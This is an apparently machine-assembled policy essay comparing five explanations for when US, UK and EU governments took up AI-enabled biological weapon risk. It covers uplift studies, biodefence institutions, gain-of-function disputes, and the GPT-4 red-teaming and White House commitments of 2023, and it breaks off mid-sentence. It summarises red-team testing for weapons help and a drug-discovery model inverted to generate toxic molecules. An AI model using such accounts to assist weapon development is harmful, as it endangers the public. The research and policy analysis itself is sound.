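# Why AI Biological Risk Rose at Different Times in US, UK and EU Policy: Five Explanations Compared

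## What needs explaining and the five explanations

AI biological risk is the risk that AI systems help someone make or use a biological weapon, or cause a dangerous outbreak by accident. In 2023, governments began to treat it as one of the leading dangers of advanced AI. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union did so at different times, with different emphases and through different kinds of institutions. At least five explanations for these differences are plausible.

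The definition covers both biosecurity and biosafety, which specialists usually treat separately. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) uses "biosecurity" for preventing the deliberate or unauthorised creation and release of harmful agents, and "biosafety" for accidents that arise from legitimate research. A government can worry about one of these problems while neglecting the other.

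### Chatbots and biological design tools

The software also comes in two kinds. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, distinguished large language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, from what he called biological design tools, which developers train on biological data, such as protein sequences, to help specialists design new proteins. The risk from chatbots is mostly that they lower barriers, by making existing knowledge usable by people who could not have used it before. Design tools might raise the ceiling of harm by letting an already skilled group make something worse than nature has produced. Sandbrink also worried about the two combined, because chatbots could help amateurs use design tools.

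How much a chatbot could help depends on what has stopped people from making biological weapons. Sandbrink's historical example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult that failed to produce them even though its lead scientist had a doctorate in virology. Laboratory work relies on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and seldom write down. Sandbrink thought an AI assistant might supply some of it, such as the small undocumented adjustments that make a procedure work, but would do little for the rest, such as the muscle memory of handling a pipette.

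The two kinds of tool pose different problems for governments because a small number of companies build the largest general models, while design tools come from many places. One analysis that Chan and colleagues cite counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. Of the 57 leading tools it examined closely, 82.5% had at least one open-source component. Officials who learn about the danger from AI companies will therefore hear mainly about chatbots, while those who learn about it from biodefence staff are more likely to think of laboratories, design tools and the firms that sell made-to-order DNA. So the tools a policy covers are some evidence, though weak, of where its drafters got their information.

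### Timing and salience

Prominence is how much official attention a risk gets, and it has two parts. Timing is when the risk first appears in official policy. Salience is the weight it then carries: its rank among other risks, the money and staff devoted to it, and the legal force of the rules that address it. Timing does not determine salience, because a government may name a risk early and spend nothing on it, or name it late and write it into binding law.

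The first major US action was Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023). The first major UK action was *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which came out of a meeting that Britain hosted. The EU's AI Act came later. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) points out that the Act mentions biological risk in connection with the "systemic risks" of general-purpose models.

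| Jurisdiction | Date | Act | What it does with biological risk | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | 30 October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | Defines a class of models partly by whether they could help non-experts obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons | Binds federal agencies; a later president can revoke it |
| UK | 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Names biotechnology, beside cybersecurity, as an area of special concern | Political statement, no legal force |
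| EU | 13 June 2024 | AI Act, recital 110 | Lists CBRN risks among systemic risks | Binding regulation, though a recital only guides how courts read the articles |

The first two dates are two days apart, and the US and the EU also signed the Bletchley Declaration, so the timing needs less explaining than the usual talk of leaders and laggards suggests. The three differ more in how prominent the risk was and in the form that policy took. The dates also depend on what one counts. In *UK Biological Security Strategy 2023*, Dowden (2023) told Parliament on 12 June that the government was publishing a plan for pandemics, biological weapons and accidents. Britain had published an earlier version in 2018. If one counts general biosecurity plans as well as AI policy, both the British and the American dates fall years before 2023.

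### The baseline answer: officials saw danger

Perhaps officials simply responded to evidence, and no special explanation is needed. The relevant evidence concerns uplift, which is how much better a person does at a harmful task with an AI model than with other sources such as a search engine. In mid-2023 nobody had published a controlled measurement of uplift. In the best-known demonstration, described by Peppin and colleagues, three small groups of students without scientific training used chatbots, but there was no comparison group using the internet alone. A study by the research organisation RAND included that comparison in January 2024. It randomly assigned 45 participants to teams with either the internet only or the internet and a language model, scored the attack plans they produced, and found no statistically significant difference. OpenAI ran a similar trial with 100 people, half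 of whom had biology doctorates, and also found no statistically significant advantage.

The American order and the Bletchley Declaration came before the controlled studies, and the first of those studies would not have justified them. Peppin and colleagues concluded at the end of 2024 that the evidence did not support popular concerns. That conclusion is now out of date, at least for work done on a computer. Chan and colleagues, reviewing the field in September 2026, report a study in which novices with AI help were 4.16 times as accurate as an internet-only group across eight sets of digital tasks. The evidence on physical work has changed less. In a randomised trial with 153 participants, access to mid-2025 models did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks.

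In a better version of the baseline answer, officials responded to forecasts. Sandbrink called the risks "still largely speculative" in 2023 but recommended precautions because the technology might advance quickly. Making policy this way is reasonable, and it would explain why concern rose generally and then rose further as results grew stronger. It doesn't explain the differences in timing well, because the papers were public and officials in Washington, London and Brussels could read them on the same day.

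That argument has two weaknesses. First, some evidence is secret. *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks* (Center for a New American Security (CNAS), 2024) quotes Jeff Alstott, a former National Security Council official, who told the Senate in September 2023 that the classified record contained "fairly recent close-ish calls" with nonstate actors attempting to use biological weapons. Alstott was talking about such weapons in general, not chatbots, but American and British officials share this kind of intelligence more readily with each other than with EU institutions. Second, companies hold some of the evidence because they test their models before release. A government that sees those results early has better evidence than its neighbours, but it has that evidence because it is close to the companies, and this closeness is one of the five explanations below.

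### Why evidence alone rarely sets an agenda

Political scientists would not expect attention to an issue to rise and fall with its danger. The standard account is John Kingdon's from 1984, which *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, summarises. Kingdon described three streams that run more or less independently: problems competing for notice, policy ideas that specialists have already worked out, and politics, meaning elections, public mood and who holds office. An issue reaches the agenda when the streams join during a short-lived "policy window", usually with the help of "policy entrepreneurs", people who invest time and resources in connecting them. Kingdon built on an older model of organisations that included, in a phrase quoted in Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), "solutions looking for issues to which they might be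 an answer". Gene synthesis screening, in which DNA sellers check what customers order and who they are, fits that description rather well. By Sandbrink's account, leading firms already screened orders voluntarily and wanted a legal baseline, so the remedy already existed when chatbots gave policymakers a new reason to consider it. *Multiple streams analysis*, by Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), adds that attention can jump suddenly, while policy changes only if policymakers are willing and able to act, which is close to the gap between timing and salience. The framework's weakness is its looseness. DeLeo and colleagues report the complaint that its users share a vocabulary but not definitions, and almost any outcome can be explained afterwards as a joining of streams.

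*Introduction* (Haas, 1992) argued that officials uncertain about a problem they cannot judge for themselves turn for an interpretation to an epistemic community, a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policy needs. Its members share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for valid knowledge, and a common policy project. Their influence lasts if they take up posts inside national administrations and international secretariats. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) applied the idea to AI researchers and adopted a list of conditions for success, including access to decision-makers and an early, technical phase of policymaking. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) objected that most research of this type has looked narrowly at groups of scientists. This research has also often looked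 at single cases. There is also some doubt whether a single community exists for biological risk. Peppin and colleagues found little cross-citation between AI safety papers and the established literature on managing biological risk, which suggests two groups with different standards of proof, each able to offer a government its own interpretation.

### Five explanations in their strongest form

**Institutional readiness.** Staff who work on biological threats will look for them in every new technology. If they already have a mandate and a budget, they can add a new concern to an existing programme without a new law or office. The US has the largest standing biodefence apparatus of the three. The EU's treaties leave national security to its member states, while Brussels has extensive machinery for regulating products. Readiness therefore predicts different forms of policy in different places,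 which the other four explanations do less naturally. It also makes a risky prediction: if a government closes its biodefence offices, the risk should fall on the policy agenda, no matter how much companies and outside experts keep warning about it.

**Funded advocacy.** On this explanation, AI biological risk rose in policy because of philanthropic money, above all from Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna and renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Experts worry about many different things, and in the strong version of this explanation, grants determine which of them have a salary, a fellowship in government and the time to write the paper that an official reads. This doesn't require bribery or insincerity. Sandbrink acknowledges in his article that Open Philanthropy funded his doctoral research, which shows that the money reached the people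 who framed the debate. It is much harder to establish whether he would have written the same article on another grant, or whether officials would have acted without it. Haas's theory already attributes experts' influence to shared belief and official uncertainty, so proponents of the funding explanation have to show that money made a further difference.

**Company proximity.** Officials cannot examine an unreleased model unless its developer lets them. For the most capable systems they depend on what companies report, and the governments that meet the companies most often will tend to adopt their list of risks. A more suspicious version of this explanation is that companies prefer to discuss spectacular future dangers because doing so makes their products look impressive and draws attention away from present harms. Governments would act in much the same way whether or not the companies were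 sincere. Peppin and colleagues assert a link of this sort, writing that media warnings, often from heads of companies and think tanks, evolved into policy activity, but they do not trace it through any particular decision. Companies also differ in their views. The same paper argues that the concern had gone beyond the evidence, and its authors include staff of two AI developers, Cohere and Mistral. A government close to firms with that view would pay less attention to the risk.

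**Pandemic politics.** COVID-19 made the idea of a biological catastrophe easy to grasp. CNAS opens its report with the pandemic and later says that dangerous laboratory incidents perhaps include COVID-19 itself. But the pandemic struck all three jurisdictions, so it cannot by itself explain the differences between them. The explanation therefore depends on the later dispute over the origin of the virus, research on dangerous pathogens and the conduct of health agencies. That dispute was fiercest in the United States, where it divided the parties. If this explanation is right, American policy should stress laboratories and accidents more than it would if terrorism were the only concern, and its emphasis should change when power changes hands. The removal test is weaker here because nobody can remove a past pandemic.

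**Summit diplomacy.** International meetings need texts that everyone can sign, and hardly any government will defend biological weapons in public. Officials drafting policy at home can then copy the agreed list of risks, which their minister has already endorsed. If this explanation is right, the host government should lead and the other governments' policies should grow more alike. Summit diplomacy may explain how concern about a risk spread, but whoever first drafted the list got the idea from somewhere, so one of the other explanations may have to account for its origin.

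| Explanation | Who moves first | Who ranks the risk highest | Form of policy | If the cause goes away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional readiness | US, then UK, EU last | US | Follows existing machinery: security in the US and UK, product regulation in the EU | Attention falls when offices close or lose money, whatever companies report |
| Funded advocacy | US and UK together, EU later | The government with most grant-supported experts in or near office; probably the UK, where a few advisers can reach the prime minister | Science: model testing, new expert bodies, wording close to that of funded papers | Slow decline after grants stop, because people already in post remain |
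| Company proximity | US, then UK, EU last | US | Science done with companies: voluntary commitments and joint testing | Attention falls if companies stop reporting danger or lose their access; a new alarming report raises it within months |
| Pandemic politics | US | US, with the parties stressing different dangers | Security, aimed at laboratories and risky research | Emphasis changes with the party in power; interest fades with memory |
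| Summit diplomacy | The host, so the UK in 2023 | The host | Science: shared assessments, declarations, the same list everywhere | The risk drops out of national texts at the next revision |
| Baseline: evidence of danger | All at about the same time | No lasting difference | No prediction | Attention follows test results up and down in all three |

The first two columns of predictions are of limited use because three of the five explanations predict that the US would move first and rank the risk highest. The column on the form of policy is more useful, and the last column is more useful still because it covers events for which the explanations make conflicting predictions. For example, if a government shuts its biodefence offices while AI companies report growing danger, attention should fall under institutional readiness but rise under company proximity.

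### Hoop tests, smoking guns and likelihood ratios

Social scientists call this kind of work process tracing, and *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) sets out its standard tests. A simple example helps explain them. Four people share a house, a cake disappears from the kitchen one afternoon, and one of them, Tom, is suspected of taking it. With no other evidence, the chance that he took it is one in four.

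Checking whether Tom was at home is a hoop test. If he was in another city, he is cleared. If he was at home, he remains a suspect, along with anyone else who was there. Checking his bedroom bin for the empty cake box is a smoking-gun test. Finding it counts heavily against him, but not finding it means little, because a careful thief would have used another bin.

The likelihood ratio puts a number on "heavily". It is the probability of finding the evidence if the suspicion is true, divided by the probability of finding it if the suspicion is false:

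likelihood ratio = P(evidence if Tom did it) ÷ P(evidence if he did not)

Suppose the box would end up in Tom's bin 30% of the time if he were guilty and 3% of the time if he were innocent. Finding it there is then 10 times as likely if he is guilty, a ratio of 10. This raises his odds of guilt from 1 to 3 (25%) to 10 to 3 (about 77%). An empty bin only lowers the chance from 25% to about 19%. For the hoop test, suppose Tom was certainly at home if guilty and had a 75% chance of being at home if innocent. The ratio is then 1.33, so learning that he was at home raises the chance of guilt from 25% to only about 31%. Evidence that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's estimate.

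Company proximity faces a hoop test of this kind, since officials must have heard the companies' claims before they acted. For funded advocacy, a smoking gun would be a drafting record showing that a grant-supported fellow wrote the clause in question. Such records seldom become public, so their absence is only weak evidence against the explanation. Collier warns against treating the categories rigidly, and the same fact can be a strong or weak test depending on what else the investigator knows.

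The arithmetic also assumed a single thief, but two housemates may have shared the cake. Collier's 2019 addendum takes up this point from the political scientist Sherry Zaks, who showed that rival explanations need not exclude one another. This plainly applies to AI biological risk. A philanthropist can pay for an expert who joins a biodefence office, reads a company's test results and drafts a summit text, so evidence for one of these steps is not evidence against the others.

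Three jurisdictions are also very few cases for testing five explanations and a baseline. The supposed causes also occur together. The United States has the largest biodefence bureaucracy, most of the leading AI companies and a great deal of the philanthropic money, so all three factors differ at once when it is compared with the EU. The jurisdictions also influence one another. A letter from members of the U.S. Senate (2024), for example, supported its case by quoting a British government report on what advanced AI might do for makers of biological weapons. Changes over time within one jurisdiction are therefore better evidence than transatlantic comparisons.

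Policy documents rarely mentioned biological risk alone. The Bletchley Declaration names "cybersecurity and biotechnology" together, and Executive Order 14110 lists both among the most pressing security risks. Some of the apparent rise in concern about biology may therefore be a rise in concern about powerful AI in general, with biology as one of the two usual examples. Institutional readiness (as far as it rests on biodefence bodies) and pandemic politics both imply that concern about biological risk should grow relative to concern about cyber risk. If the two only ever rise together, that would be some evidence against those explanations and for accounts in which officials adopted someone else's list of risks.

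## Biodefence bodies and pandemic politics before 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. By then the United States had spent two decades building up its biodefence, Britain had a national biological security strategy, and the EU had a health emergency authority that was just over a year old. All three had lived through nearly three years of COVID-19. The explanations based on institutional readiness and pandemic politics both rely on conditions that existed before ChatGPT. If either explanation were enough on its own, officials should have been worrying about AI and biology in 2021 and 2022.

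### What each government had in November 2022

The American biodefence system took its present shape after the autumn of 2001, when letters containing anthrax spores killed five people. Congress and the Bush administration responded with new bodies and funding. The new Department of Homeland Security acquired a biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland. Project BioShield, a 2004 law, set aside $5.6 billion over ten years for vaccines and drugs that have no ordinary market. In 2006 Congress created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), inside the health department, to get them developed. BARDA received $745 million for the 2022 financial year. When the White House announced a new biodefence strategy in 2018, the anthrax letters were still the first incident it named.

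That strategy, the White House's *National Biodefense Strategy* (2018), put natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks under a single plan and made the health secretary responsible for carrying it out. The Biden administration replaced it in October 2022. According to *Frequently Asked Questions* from ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, the new version stayed close to the old one. The main differences were more emphasis on the links between human, animal and environmental health, a very detailed implementation plan, and a single coordinator in the White House.

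The coordinator's powers come from the White House's *National Security Memorandum/NSM-15* (2022), which President Biden signed on 18 October, six weeks before ChatGPT appeared. He addressed it to 29 officials, including the vice president and the head of the FBI, and gave the lead to the national security adviser. The National Security Council's directorate for Global Health Security and Biodefense had to convene the main agencies at least once a quarter and report on their progress. The Obama administration had created this directorate after the West African Ebola epidemic, the Trump administration merged it into another in 2018, and Biden restored it in 2021. Agencies had to state in their budget requests what they spent on biodefence. The director of national intelligence had to assess possible attackers and their methods within 180 days, and again every year. Several officials in Washington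 were therefore required to check for new developments in biological threats on a fixed schedule.

Some specialists thought the system was weaker than it looked. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, wrote in 2022 for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point that intelligence agencies in the US and elsewhere had not made biosecurity a priority in recent years. The administration asked Congress for $88 billion over five years for pandemic preparedness and biodefence but did not get it. In 2024 CNAS still thought the country had made only limited progress since COVID-19.

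Britain's oldest institution of this kind is Porton Down, a military research site in Wiltshire that opened in 1916. It houses much of the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), which studies dangerous pathogens and chemical agents for the Ministry of Defence. The UK Health Security Agency, which took over protecting the public from infectious disease in 2021, also has high-containment laboratories there. The 2018 Biological Security Strategy, from the home, health and environment departments, covered natural, accidental and deliberate threats together, as the American strategy of the same year did. It had four parts (understand, prevent, detect, respond) and left most of the work with the departments. When the government replaced the strategy in June 2023, it put its total spending on biological security at about £1.5 billion a year.

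National security stays with the member states, so the EU worked through health bodies. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC), which began work in Stockholm in 2005, collects data on outbreaks and gives advice. The Health Emergency Preparedness and Response Authority (HERA), a department of the European Commission created in September 2021, works to ensure that vaccines, drugs and equipment exist and that Europe can get them. In July 2022 HERA named chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats as one of its three priorities, alongside pandemic pathogens and antimicrobial resistance. Its remit therefore included biological attack, but its response was to develop and stockpile medicines.

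| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main bodies | National Security Council directorate; BARDA; Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC); Homeland Security laboratory at Fort Detrick | Dstl at Porton Down; UK Health Security Agency | HERA; ECDC |
| In the lead | National security adviser | Several departments jointly | European Commission, for health only |
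| Official money | BARDA: $745 million in 2022 | About £1.5 billion a year across government | HERA: €6 billion for 2022–2027; ECDC: about €60 million a year before COVID-19 |
| Official staff | No single total | Dstl: more than 4,000, across all military science | ECDC: fewer than 300 before COVID-19 |

The figures cover different things, so they don't support a precise ranking of the three jurisdictions. The British total covers most government work on biological threats of any kind, while BARDA is only one US agency among many, and HERA spends largely on products. The difference in function is clearer, because the US and Britain each had people with access to intelligence who worked on biological weapons as a security problem, and the EU institutions had almost none.

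### A quarrel about virology that began before COVID-19

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new ability. Much of it is useful. The disputed part makes a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful, usually to learn what nature might produce. *Gain-of-function virology as dual-use research of concern* (Kelle and Dando, 2026) traces how this work became a security matter in the United States. This can happen through what the paper calls "riskification", where people with authority describe a diffuse danger that experts should manage, or "threatification", where they describe an immediate danger that justifies exceptional measures.

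The history of these bodies starts with the fear of terrorism after 2001. The US National Academies asked a committee of 17 experts, mostly life scientists, how to keep biotechnology out of terrorists' hands without slowing it down. The committee, led by the biologist Gerald Fink, looked at three virology papers that had alarmed the press. It concluded that the alarm was largely misplaced, partly because publishing the papers had alerted other scientists to what was possible. Its 2004 report proposed reviewing seven classes of risky experiment, with scientists themselves doing most of the reviewing. The report also led to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, whose 2007 framework made "unfettered progress and communication of science" the default.

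Two experiments with H5N1 bird flu strained that arrangement in the early 2010s. Both teams had US government funding and made the virus more transmissible between mammals. The board first recommended that the journals leave out parts of the papers, then changed its mind, unanimously for one paper and by 12 votes to 6 for the other. In March 2012 the government issued a policy on research with 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins. A run of accidents followed in 2014. A CDC laboratory may have exposed dozens of its employees to anthrax, and forgotten vials of smallpox virus turned up in an unsecured storage room at the National Institutes of Health. The White House then paused funding for some gain-of-function experiments, and in 2017 officials replaced the pause with a case-by-case review. Only four projects have gone through these reviews.

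The advisory board had a mandate to consider deliberate misuse, but its discussions of the flu papers shifted towards accidents. Two scientists quoted by Kelle and Dando explained that this happened because assessing misuse requires estimating how likely somebody is to do harm on purpose, and the information for that often doesn't exist. Anyone who tries to estimate the danger from chatbots has the same problem.

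One of the two bird flu teams worked in Rotterdam, and the Dutch government required its leader to obtain an export licence before he sent his manuscript to an American journal. Washington thus treated the research as a question of science funding and publication, while the Dutch national government treated it as a question of trade control.

By 2019, the United States had an advisory board, official categories for worrying research, and fifteen years of argument about who should police it. All of this predates COVID-19 and any serious official interest in AI.

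### COVID-19 in Washington, London and Brussels

The pandemic turned a specialists' argument into a partisan one. An early paper in *Nature Medicine* ruled out a laboratory origin for the virus, and for some time people who suspected one were seen as conspiracy theorists. The suspicion returned, partly because American research agencies had indirectly funded coronavirus work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Kelle and Dando think the public evidence is still too thin to decide the matter. Whatever the answer, the suspicion led members of Congress, especially Republicans, to treat gain-of-function research as a threat that scientists could not be left to manage.

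The pandemic was a prominent issue in US politics before 2023, but it had not yet led to strict rules for virology, let alone for AI. At the end of 2022 Congress authorised the White House science office to set binding rules for federally funded research, and created an Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response in the president's executive office. But Kelle and Dando place the real change of approach later, in the Senate hearings of 2024 and President Trump's 2025 order on gain-of-function research. The Biden administration's policy of May 2024 even dropped an earlier principle that funders should support creating a dangerous virus only if it might arise naturally.

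It had changed the official description of the danger, though. The 2018 White House strategy covers deliberate and accidental threats together in one short passage. Its successor, the White House's *National Biodefense Strategy and Implementation Plan* (2022), gives accidents their own heading and warns that they may be increasing as more laboratories do high-risk research without proper oversight. The pandemic politics explanation predicts this change for the United States, and it happened under a Democratic president, when Republicans were complaining loudest about laboratories.

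In Britain the main argument was about preparedness. Two House of Commons committees reported in October 2021 that pandemic planning had focused too narrowly on influenza, and the public inquiry that the government set up in 2022 examined resilience and preparedness first. Some British scientists and politicians thought a laboratory leak likely, but no major party took up the issue. Arguments about preparedness strengthen the case for a biological security strategy because they lead naturally to the conclusion that the state should plan further ahead.

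EU officials argued about vaccine supply. The Commission bought vaccines on behalf of the member states, AstraZeneca delivered far fewer doses than expected in early 2021, and the Commission responded with export controls and a lawsuit. HERA came out of that experience, which largely explains why it mainly buys and stockpiles medical supplies. The lesson European officials took from the pandemic had little to do with laboratories or weapons.

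The laboratory dispute may have stayed American partly because so much of the research was American. Kelle and Dando cite a count in which US researchers accounted for slightly more than half of the world's publications on gain-of-function and loss-of-function work between 2000 and 2022. However, they studied only the United States, so their article cannot show why similar disputes did not become prominent elsewhere.

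### Warnings about AI and biology before 2023

The most prominent American warning came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had created in 2018. *Defending America in the AI Era*, the opening part of its March 2021 final report, listed five threats that AI had created or soon would. AI-enabled biotechnology was the fifth, after propaganda, the harvesting of personal data, cyber attacks and attacks on AI systems themselves. The commission mentioned COVID-19 and said AI might allow a pathogen to be "specifically engineered for lethality or to target a genetic profile". It then discussed China, the Chinese gene-sequencing company BGI and the genetic data of Americans. Its concern was a rival state with large data sets, and it did not mention amateurs using chatbots.

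They also recommended that the government update the National Biodefense Strategy to cover a wider range of threats, such as human enhancement and the malicious use of genetic data. The government's response is a test of institutional readiness. It updated the strategy nineteen months later, but the new version does not mention artificial intelligence. The closest it comes is listing the "computational sciences" among the fields that biodefence needs to draw on.

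A second warning began when Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's institute for nuclear, biological and chemical protection, invited a small American drug company to speak at a conference about how others might misuse its software. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) reports that the company's staff then took a model that normally avoids toxicity and had it seek toxicity instead. In less than six hours it generated 40,000 molecules, including known nerve agents and new compounds that it predicted would be more toxic. Nobody made or tested any of them.

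King's College London, a co-author's university, called the paper a "wake-up call" in *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). The authors also briefed the White House science office, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. In the same article, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies past weapons programmes at George Mason University, objected that what looks possible in theory has repeatedly proved impossible in practice, and that regulation could be premature.

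The experiment involved chemicals, not germs. Journalists blurred this distinction almost at once. Tech Brew's *Drug discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022) has chemical weapons in its headline and "bioweapons" in its text. The definitions in the 2022 White House strategy exclude toxic substances that count solely as chemical weapons, so the best-known demonstration of AI's potential for mass harm fell outside the remit of the biodefence staff. It could still have prompted them to ask what similar software might do with proteins or genomes, but the strategy, which appeared seven months later, shows no sign that it did.

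Biosecurity specialists outside government paid little more attention to AI. Yassif's long article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point covers how terrorists might exploit modern biology and what to do about it. The article mentions AI as a contributor to the danger only once, in a sentence on faster laboratory work, and also mentions machine learning as a way for intelligence analysts to spot attackers. Her main proposals concern DNA synthesis, research funding and scientific publishing. European officials paid even less attention to the risk. The Commission organised its April 2021 proposal for an AI Act around uses such as hiring, credit and policing.

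Officials in Washington had therefore heard about AI biological risk before 2023, from a congressional commission and from working scientists. But it received very little political attention, and no government had created an office, a budget line or a rule for it.

### Timing, form and staying power

Biodefence bodies and memories of the pandemic can't by themselves explain why so much happened on AI biological risk in 2023, because both were also present in 2021 and 2022, when almost nothing did.

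Institutional readiness might still explain the American timing, because the US institutions had recently changed. The White House took over coordination only in October 2022, and the first intelligence assessment under the new memorandum was due in mid-April 2023, a month after OpenAI released GPT-4. The new arrangements may have needed a few months to take effect, which is hard to rule out because the assessments go to the national security adviser and not to the public. But Britain had no comparable reorganisation in those months and its AI policy turned to the same risk in the same year, so the trigger is more likely to be something that reached both governments in 2023.

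The 2022 strategy also left out AI, which is about what one would expect if biodefence staff needed an outside push to put it on their agenda. If they would have done so on their own, the omission would be surprising, because the commission had already asked for a wider view of biological threats and the drug-discovery authors had briefed the White House science office. This evidence favours an outside push but is not decisive, because a strategy that some twenty agencies must agree on will lag behind what individual officials think, and some of the work is secret.

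The same objection applies to two of the other explanations in their simplest forms. NSCAI's *Final Report* lists Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as chair, and its other members include Andrew Jassy of Amazon, Safra Catz of Oracle, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Jason Matheny. Matheny had founded a research centre at Georgetown University with a large grant from Open Philanthropy, and Yassif had run Open Philanthropy's biosecurity grants before she joined the Nuclear Threat Initiative. In 2021, technology executives and people with philanthropic backing already sat on an official body devoted to AI and security, and biology came fifth out of five. The presence of company executives or grant money is therefore too general to explain what changed in 2023. The drug-discovery paper is also awkward for the funding explanation, since it acknowledges support from the US National Institutes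 of Health and the invitation came from a Swiss government laboratory.

Readiness better explains the form that policy took. The 2022 implementation plan already directed agencies to improve the screening of DNA synthesis orders, with the White House science office among the leads, and the health department had issued voluntary guidance to DNA sellers as early as 2010, so both government and industry had already partly developed a remedy. Officials also fitted AI into the existing oversight of research. The May 2024 policy on dangerous research included a limited discussion of work done purely on computers, and *Virologist Opinions*, an interview study of virologists, describes how concern about AI brought such work into a debate previously about laboratories. In the EU, neither HERA nor ECDC has authority over software, so readiness predicts product regulation there.

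The 2023 US executive order and the EU AI Act both group biological risks with chemical, radiological and nuclear ones (CBRN), which fits the biodefence explanation less well. This grouping comes from offices that deal with weapons of mass destruction, whereas the US biodefence strategy groups biological attacks with natural epidemics and leaves out chemical weapons. Because those offices are also standing institutions, the grouping is still consistent with the broader explanation that existing institutions were ready to take up the issue, but nothing in the wording suggests that it came from the biodefence directorate.

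It is harder to credit institutions with sustaining attention to the risk, at least in the United States, because the institutions themselves have been unstable. The National Security Council directorate had already disappeared once and returned by 2022. *Biosecurity 2026* (Buchanan, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop held at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in March 2026, where participants described nearly thirty years of boom and bust in White House interest under six administrations. They also thought that the meeting of AI and biology had gone from a "boutique issue" to a central one in two years, during which the government stood down several of its biosecurity bodies, including the White House coordinating function. If they are right, attention to the risk rose as readiness fell. These are specialists' impressions, not a measure of official policy, and specialists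 may talk more about a danger when the government does less about it.

The biodefence establishment also seems to have taken up the subject late. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a private panel of former officials and politicians that has pressed Washington on these questions for a decade, keeps a list of technologies it wants the government to fund. According to its *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (2026), the commission added AI as the sixteenth priority in the summer of 2026, nearly three years after the American executive order.

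## AI companies' warnings and the White House commitments of July 2023

AI companies began to report publicly on biological risk in their own products in March 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March with the *GPT-4 System Card*, a long account of the model's dangers. Four months later, the White House described biosecurity as one of the most significant risks of AI.

### What OpenAI reported in March

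OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and that month began recruiting outside experts, eventually more than 50, for red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get harmful output from a model. Some tested whether GPT-4 could help someone obtain nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapons. They put the same questions to the model and to ordinary search engines, and found that the model sometimes saved several hours of research without loss of accuracy. People with no scientific training stood to benefit most. But many answers were too vague to use, long ones tended to contain errors, and OpenAI concluded that access to GPT-4 was not enough to make a weapon. OpenAI listed twelve kinds of risk, one of which included biological weapons.

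Not all the testers were alarmed. Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations, who spent about ten hours probing an early version of GPT-4, told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, "I didn't think it was that scary," though she had mainly tested for disinformation and hacking (Gaulkin, *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do...*, 2023). John Burden, who studies AI evaluation at Cambridge, told Gaulkin that he had never before seen a developer write whole paragraphs about such dangers in an actual system.

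One prominent warning came from outside the companies, six days before OpenAI released GPT-4. Jason Matheny, the former member of the national AI commission, had since worked in the White House and become head of RAND. In his statement of 28 February, *RAND President and CEO Presenting to House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence* (2023), he treated synthetic biology and AI as separate threats, and the dangers he attributed to AI were cyber weapons and disinformation. On 8 March, in *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (2023), he told a Senate committee that AI might also help to design advanced biological weapons. In April, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he told another committee that the use of AI to develop new cyber weapons and bioweapons kept him up at night. His concern in the March testimony was that skilled designers could make pathogens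 "much more destructive than those found in nature", whereas OpenAI had written mostly about amateurs.

### From the May meeting to the July commitments

On 4 May Vice President Harris and senior officials met the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google. The White House readout (2023) covers risks to security, civil rights, privacy, jobs and democratic values, but does not mention biology. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, attended. Biden had put him in charge of biodefence the previous October, and he may have raised the subject, since readouts leave a lot out. The companies then asked for a follow-up meeting, which dealt with cybersecurity.

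Twelve days later Sam Altman of OpenAI testified in the Senate. Senator Jon Ossoff pressed him to say which capabilities should trigger regulation. Altman answered reluctantly, The Washington Times (2023) reported, and gave two examples: a model that could manipulate people's beliefs or behaviour, and a model that could help create "novel biological agents".

On 21 July President Biden announced voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts. The White House's accompanying fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), says this testing would protect people from "some of the most significant sources of AI risks" and gives two examples, biosecurity and cybersecurity.

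The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), has five subjects for red-teaming:

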